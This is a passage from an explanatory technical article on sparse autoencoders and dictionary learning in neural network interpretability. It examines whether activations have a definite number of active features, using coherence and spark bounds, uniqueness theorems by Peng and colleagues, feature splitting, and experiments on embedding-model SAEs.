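Someone who believes in a true number can reply that we should count families of values instead of directions. In the circle example, every point has one active family, regardless of N. The weekdays also give a count of one, whether we treat them as one family or as seven features that never occur together. A network could therefore have a definite number of active families even if its number of active directions is arbitrary.

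To use this number, researchers need to identify the families. Block dictionaries are designed to learn them directly by giving each family a small subspace. On synthetic data with known families, Fel and colleagues found that a single block reconstructed between 93 and 97 percent of a family's variance, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary TopK SAE. On the image model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available, so the size of a family seems fairly stable. The number of active blocks was less stable. Reconstruction improved steadily with more active blocks, larger blocks and larger dictionaries, and the researchers had to set all three.

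Groups of directions don't always match families either, because they can merge families or split them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a GPT-2 dictionary with 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active per token. One group responds to days, months, years and seasons, so it combines several plausible families. In Mistral, the researchers selected eight groups that responded to month names, although two of them accounted for 67 percent of the response. The corresponding selection from an ordinary SAE had 77 latents, so grouping brings the count much closer to one.

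Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured such errors on synthetic data with 64 straight and 64 curved features, four of which were active in each vector. They gave the dictionary the correct number of active blocks and made each block large enough for any feature. Some features still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split. Some blocks also combined up to three straight features, and dictionaries with blocks of different sizes failed to assign features to blocks of the right size.

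Their best remedy makes overlapping blocks compete for the same feature. It raised the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 percent, but someone still has to choose the number of active blocks. They tried 4, 6 and 8, and recovery was best at 4, the true value, but this check only works when the features are known.

We can instead train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. Grouping them by similar direction is unreliable, since the latents that span a family may be at right angles to one another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents switches on together or excludes each other after accounting for the other latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But latents that belong to several families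 blur the groups, and the researchers call the method a workaround. They did not use it to count how many families are active on each token.

Even with a perfect method, we would still have to decide when to count a family as a single feature. In their work on circles, Engels and colleagues propose that a feature is irreducible if no rotation separates it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle passes this test, but latitude and longitude would count as two features if they varied independently.

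Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so the researchers measure degrees of dependence. For example, the places people write about are not spread evenly over the globe, so latitude and longitude are somewhat dependent. A location would therefore count as one feature under a strict test and two under a more tolerant test.

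## Proofs that a sparse dictionary is unique

Points on a circle have no definite number of active directions because the circle looks the same after any rotation. For some other kinds of data, mathematicians have proved that only one sparse description exists, so the number of active features is definite. Such a proof applies to a neural network only if the network's activations satisfy the proof's assumptions.

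### When we already know the dictionary

Suppose first that we know all the directions and only want to find out which ones are active. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad published a condition that uses only the coherence μ, the largest overlap between two directions. If an activation vector is a sum of k directions and

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2,

then no other sum of k or fewer directions gives the same vector.

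If two different sums of at most k directions gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The other directions in that combination must cancel the one with the largest coefficient, c, but each can contribute at most μc along it. Cancelling it therefore takes at least 1/μ others, or at least 1 + 1/μ directions in total. So if 2k < 1 + 1/μ, the two sums must be the same.

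The earlier dictionary with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) has a coherence of 0.8, so the condition holds only for k = 1. The vector (3, 4) can be written with one direction only as 5c, while (4, 4) can be written with two directions in two ways.

Large dictionaries have trouble meeting the condition, because many directions in few dimensions have to overlap. For n directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound limits how low the coherence can be:

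μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For 32,768 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this gives 0.020. Even a perfectly arranged dictionary would therefore guarantee uniqueness for at most 25 active features, and less tidy dictionaries do much worse:

| 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions | Coherence | Active features guaranteed unique |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible arrangement | 0.020 | 25 |
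| Random directions | about 0.125 | 4 |
| Any dictionary whose closest pair has a cosine of 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A count of 200 could still be unambiguous despite these numbers, because the condition covers the worst case and depends only on the closest pair of directions. A more exact condition uses the *spark*, the smallest number of directions that can combine to give zero. A sum of k directions is unique if the spark is greater than 2k. Any 2,305 directions in 2,304 dimensions can combine to give zero, so this condition can never cover more than 1,152 active features. Random directions reach that limit, but only for exact sums. Near the limit, very different sums give almost the same vector, so a little noise can make them impossible to tell apart.

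The condition also doesn't use the constraint that coefficients can't be negative. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The coherence is 0.5, so Donoho and Elad's condition covers only one active colour. With nonnegative coefficients, sums of two colours are unique too. Uniqueness fails when all three are active. For example, a salmon colour with strengths 1, 2/3 and 2/3 has the same vector as a dark red with strength 1/3, so its sparsest description has one active colour instead of three.

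The worst case may also be rare. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are fully present or absent. They detect them by taking the dot product of the vector with every direction, adding an offset and setting negative results to zero. For the best-arranged dictionaries, this works for every set of up to on the order of √d active features. If the features are active independently at random, it works with high probability for up to on the order of d/log n.

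For the Gemma example, √d is 48 and d/log n is about 220. The second number falls in the range where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the least overlap, but this match is not evidence, because "on the order of" leaves out a constant factor. If the directions are random and the features are equally strong, this detection method is roughly estimated to start failing at 50 or 60 active features. A method that searches for the best combination could work with more.

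### When nobody knows the dictionary

For a real network, we have to learn the directions from the activation vectors. Older theorems show that varied enough data determine the dictionary if we already know its size and the largest number of features active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) lets both numbers vary, so its result is much more relevant to whether activations have a true number of active features.

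They start from a postulate. For every input x, the network's vector is exactly

f(x) = A z(x),

where A contains M directions of length one and z(x) contains their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K are nonzero. Peng and colleagues call these M features *atomic*. They also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so that the vector determines the strengths. Any competing dictionary has to meet the same requirement for its own maximum number of active latents, k.

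The theorem also requires the data to be *K-rich*. For every set of K features, there must be inputs on which no other features are active, and the K features' strengths on those inputs must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, strengths that vary independently over a range meet this second condition, but (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) do not, because they lie on a single line.

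Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 applies to any dictionary that describes every vector exactly. Such a dictionary needs at least K active latents on some input, however many directions it contains. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K on some input. If it has M directions and never needs more than K active latents, it must be the atomic dictionary, perhaps in a different order. We can extend the argument to larger dictionaries that never need more than K active latents, which must contain all the atomic directions and never use the others.

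These proofs are the strongest case for a true number of active features. If their assumptions hold, the data determine both K and how many features are active on each input.

### How the proof works

The vectors built from any K atomic features fill a K-dimensional space, and a competing dictionary represents each of these vectors with at most k directions. The dictionary has only finitely many sets of k directions, and finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a K-dimensional space. One set of k directions must therefore span the whole space, which is possible only if k is at least K, so no exact dictionary is sparser.

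If the competing dictionary also has M directions and uses at most K of them at a time, each set of K atomic features spans the same space as some set of K competing directions. With K = 2, for example, the planes spanned by {tree, dog} and {tree, car} meet in a single line, the direction for "tree". The matching planes of the competing dictionary meet in the same line, so that dictionary must also contain the direction for "tree".

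The hardest case is a smaller competing dictionary with k below 2K. Each atomic direction is then a sum of certain competing directions, and Peng and colleagues link it to each of them. Any group of up to 2K atomic directions links to at least as many competing directions, because the group spans as many dimensions as it has members. Any group of up to K links to at most 2K − 1, because one set of k competing directions covers the whole group. A new lemma shows that these two facts about small groups imply that every group links to at least as many competing directions as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atomic direction can then be paired with a different competing direction, so the competing dictionary can't be smaller. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves and used AI to prove the final ones. They also provide formal versions for the proof checker Lean.

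A further theorem gives a minimum that grows with the number of missing directions. For almost every choice of atomic directions, if an exact dictionary has M′ directions, with M′ greater than d but less than M, the number of active latents on some input must be at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M.

In 2,304 dimensions, the new minimum is 232 for a dictionary that is 10 percent too small. That would be far above the 20 that Theorem 1 requires if K were 10, but it would add nothing if K were 128, because Theorem 1 would already require 256.

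### The "sidewalktree" example

Peng and colleagues explain the theorem with a game about inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save space. But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to add a second word, "nosidewalk". If every combination of K things can occur, some scenes contain a tree without a sidewalk and K − 1 other things. Describing these scenes takes K words with an ordinary vocabulary and K + 1 with the invented one.

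This argument depends on K being a maximum rather than an average. Suppose nine out of ten trees stand beside a sidewalk and sidewalks never appear without trees. Describing a tree and its surroundings then takes an average of 1.9 words with "tree" and "sidewalk" but only 1.1 with the invented words "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so the invented vocabulary is sparser by average L0.

A vocabulary with "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree" would bring the average down to 1. The theorem's assumptions exclude this vocabulary because its three directions lie in one plane and can cancel out. The exclusion makes little difference when the description must be exact and the strengths vary independently, since the combined direction would almost never fit a vector exactly. It matters much more when some error is acceptable, as in the earlier example of two features with slightly unequal strengths.

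Richness is an even stronger assumption. A model that accepts texts up to some maximum length has finitely many possible inputs, and any finite set of vectors fits on finitely many lines. Strictly speaking, no such model is K-rich for any K above 1. A dictionary with one direction for every possible input could describe each vector with a single latent, as long as no two directions were almost the same. The theorem could still be a good guide in practice because such a dictionary would be absurdly large, but the reason to reject the dictionary would then be its size.

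Every combination of K features also has to occur. With 131,072 features and K = 128, there are about 10⁴³⁹ combinations, many of which would make no sense in a text. A feature that never occurs without another one, like f₂ in the earlier example with f₁ and f₁ + f₂, also violates this assumption.

### Feature splitting and the recovery principle

Trained SAEs don't look like approximations of one true dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). The paper presents evidence that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic.

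The researchers tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Other latents resembled existing ones and had to replace them. These replacements lowered L0 on average, because the larger SAE described similar information with fewer active latents.

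"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents were atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The paper also gives an example in which the number of active latents depends on the size of the dictionary. If objects come in three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can represent a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, though they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

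Theorem 1 does not rule out the nine-latent dictionary, even though that dictionary is sparser than the one with six. The theorem requires richness, and the example isn't rich because no object is both red and blue. The nine latents also work only if colour and shape always have strengths in the same ratio. If a square could be strongly or faintly blue, a single direction for "blue square" would not fit every case.

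Peng and colleagues answer the broader objection with a theorem about SAEs that are too small and only approximately right. Suppose that an SAE has m latents, fewer than M, with at most K active, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. The SAE then contains a close match for feature i whenever

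pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE should find more of the common features and keep those that smaller SAEs found. They call this the *recovery principle*. It requires, among other things, that exactly K features are active on every input and that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other one.

The theorem guarantees only a short list of features. If pᵢ falls with rank like 1/i², the list has on the order of √m features, or 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents, ignoring an unknown constant. If pᵢ falls more slowly than 1/i, the theorem gives no such guarantee. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

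Their account of feature splitting uses a family of three features: "pet", "cat" and "dog". What an SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spare for them:

| Latents for the family | Directions learned | Active latents for a cat | Is one latent active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·pet + cat + dog | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | Yes |

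The general latent disappears at the middle size and returns when the dictionary is large enough. On this view, splitting is a temporary effect of increasing the dictionary size.

But size alone doesn't produce the last row. If "pet" and "cat" always have the same strength, two latents reconstruct every animal exactly, with half as many active at a time. A third latent helps only if the strengths vary and k allows both "pet" and "cat" to be active. Otherwise the SAE could use that latent for something else.

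Families like this one break the assumption that features can occur separately, so Peng and colleagues prove a second version in which each active family contributes a parent and one of its two children. The SAE then recovers when each feature is active, but the child's direction is not unique. With strengths z_p and z_c for parent p and child c,

z_p·p + z_c·c = (z_p + t·z_c)·p + z_c·(c − t·p)

for any t. When t is positive, the same two latents are active on both sides, so the count stays the same. The theorem allows the child to be stronger than the parent, which rules out negative values of t. If the two strengths were always equal, t = −1 would give the parent a coefficient of zero, and one latent would do the work of two.

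### Tests on two embedding models

Researchers can test some predictions of the recovery principle without knowing the atomic features. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into one vector. They used about 90 million texts, and their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 latents.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger one. Two latents match if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of latents had such matches for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron. In the SAEs with 32,768 latents, the shares were 49 percent for Gemini and 39 percent for Nemotron. As the theory predicts, latents that were active on more texts were more likely to have these matches, especially in the larger dictionaries.

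These figures look better when compared with the agreement between two Gemini SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds, which was 87 percent at 4,096 latents and 55 percent at 32,768. Much of the failure to persist may therefore come from variation between training runs rather than from the growth of the dictionary.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share features that are common in both collections. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE directions matched across five collections, some of which had no datasets in common. For principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, at most 15 percent of directions matched, and usually about 1 percent. Similar covariance alone therefore doesn't explain the agreement between SAEs.

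The last prediction is that large SAEs contain both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of organisms. Single latents identified the categories at every level of these hierarchies best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

Some general features also disappeared and returned. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active for at least 88 percent of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was active for all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 percent of the words in each of the other groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" was again active for at least 93 percent of the words in every group, and the letter pairs also had separate latents.

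However, the researchers had raised k along with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When they retrained smaller SAEs with k = 128, the temporary loss of general features disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from setting k too low. This result supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that too few active latents force an SAE to blend features, but weakens the evidence that larger dictionaries brought the lost features back.

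Among the latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice the k, so here too either change could have reduced the overlap.

### Stable directions don't determine K

None of these tests measures K. Peng and colleagues set k to 32, 64 or 128 by hand, and their results show that many directions hardly depend on the choice. For Gemini, the share of directions that matched between two SAEs of the same size was:

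| Dictionary size | Same k, different seeds | Different k | Values of k compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 76% | 32 and 128 |
| 4,096 | 87% | 72% | 32 and 128 |
| 32,768 | 55% | 50% | 64 and 128 |

In the largest of these SAEs, doubling k changed the directions only slightly more than changing the seed did. This is encouraging for finding real features without knowing K. But since a direction can be stable while the number of active latents doubles or quadruples, we can't use its stability to determine which number is right.

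Raising k didn't generally make directions more persistent either. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, the share of directions that persisted in every larger SAE fell as k rose, from 73 to 59 percent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 percent for Nemotron. Peng and colleagues think this supports the usual practice of raising k with dictionary size. If they are right, the best k for a small SAE is below K. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs with 25 latents had a target of 7.6 on data with 11 active features.

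The researchers used simulations to vary k while knowing K, the true number of active features. They generated 512-dimensional vectors from 4,096 random directions, with exactly eight active in each vector. In a second version, they grouped the features into families of one parent and two children. They trained SAEs with k between 1 and 32. In the first version, with k = 8, about 94 to 96 percent of latents had a match in every larger SAE, meaning a latent that was active on nearly the same vectors. Setting k far below 8 damaged these activation patterns more than the directions. The researchers conclude that k matters but doesn't have to be exactly right.

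So even with a known K, directions can persist when k is wrong. Activation patterns are a better guide to whether k is much too low, but this test needs a series of SAEs of different sizes. Because the test allows for some error, it would probably give a range rather than a single number.

The simulations are also encouraging because the SAEs worked well with eight active features, while Donoho and Elad's condition would typically cover only about two for so many random directions. But the data were exact sums with independent strengths and no noise, so the simulations can't show whether real activation vectors meet the theorem's assumptions.

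It is also unclear what K would count in the embedding models. Each vector represents a whole text, which for Gemini could be up to 10,000 characters long, so its K isn't comparable with estimates for single tokens in Gemma-2-2B. The largest Gemini SAE has separate latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, and a text about hash browns would typically activate all three. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs, such as food and potatoes, in this SAE. If larger dictionaries contained more levels of detail, the number of active features would keep growing until the dictionary was complete, and nobody knows how large a complete dictionary would be.

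### Other assumptions about the features

The postulate that activation vectors are exact sparse sums is open to question. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) try to derive it from how a network learns to classify its inputs. In their model, the correct labels depend on hidden variables through a limited number of linear measurements. If the network has at least as many dimensions as there are independent measurements, the part of its activation vector that affects the output is a linear function of the hidden variables. If also at most k hidden variables are nonzero and the spark of the measurements is greater than 2k, that part uniquely determines every hidden variable.

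The theorem takes k as given and doesn't provide a way to find it. Zhou and Klindt also prove that when a network has too few dimensions, its best representation is generally nonlinear. A network that needs more independent measurements than it has dimensions might have no exact dictionary, in which case Theorem 1 wouldn't apply.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow the number of features to differ from the number of latents. They model each activation vector as a sum of at most s features with nonnegative strengths, and note that this decomposition isn't unique without further conditions. They prove that, under suitable conditions, all the features can be recovered by a training method that adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent is active. The sum of these frequencies is L0, the average number of active latents, so the method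 also controls L0. Its success on data generated from their mathematical model therefore doesn't reveal the right L0 for a network.

The result is very different if we don't assume that a fixed number of features exists. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) studies which dictionary is best under an L1 penalty, whatever process produced the data. As in the circle example, a single latent that points straight at a vector never needs a larger coefficient than the sum of the coefficients needed when several latents are combined. So with unlimited latents, there is always a best dictionary that uses at most one latent per vector.

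The number of latents this takes depends on the data and the penalty. Vectors that lie on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share a latent, and vectors within a certain distance of the offset need none. A stronger penalty increases that distance, so fewer latents are needed. If every vector had its own direction from the offset, as we would expect with independently varying strengths, the dictionary would need about as many latents as there are vectors outside that distance. Real SAEs are far smaller, but the L1 penalty can favour combined latents even at sizes well below this limit.

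Dorrell also proves that an optimal L1 dictionary can't contain a latent for "labrador" that is active only when a separate latent for "dog" is active. A GPT-2 SAE had no violations of this rule among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text it was trained on. Peng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for SAEs that limit the number of active latents without penalizing their strengths, and their Gemini SAE has many latents that are usually active only alongside a more general one. Both results match the theorems' predictions, though the two studies use different models and criteria. An L1 SAE would represent a labrador with one latent that combines the breed with "dog", while the other kind would use two.
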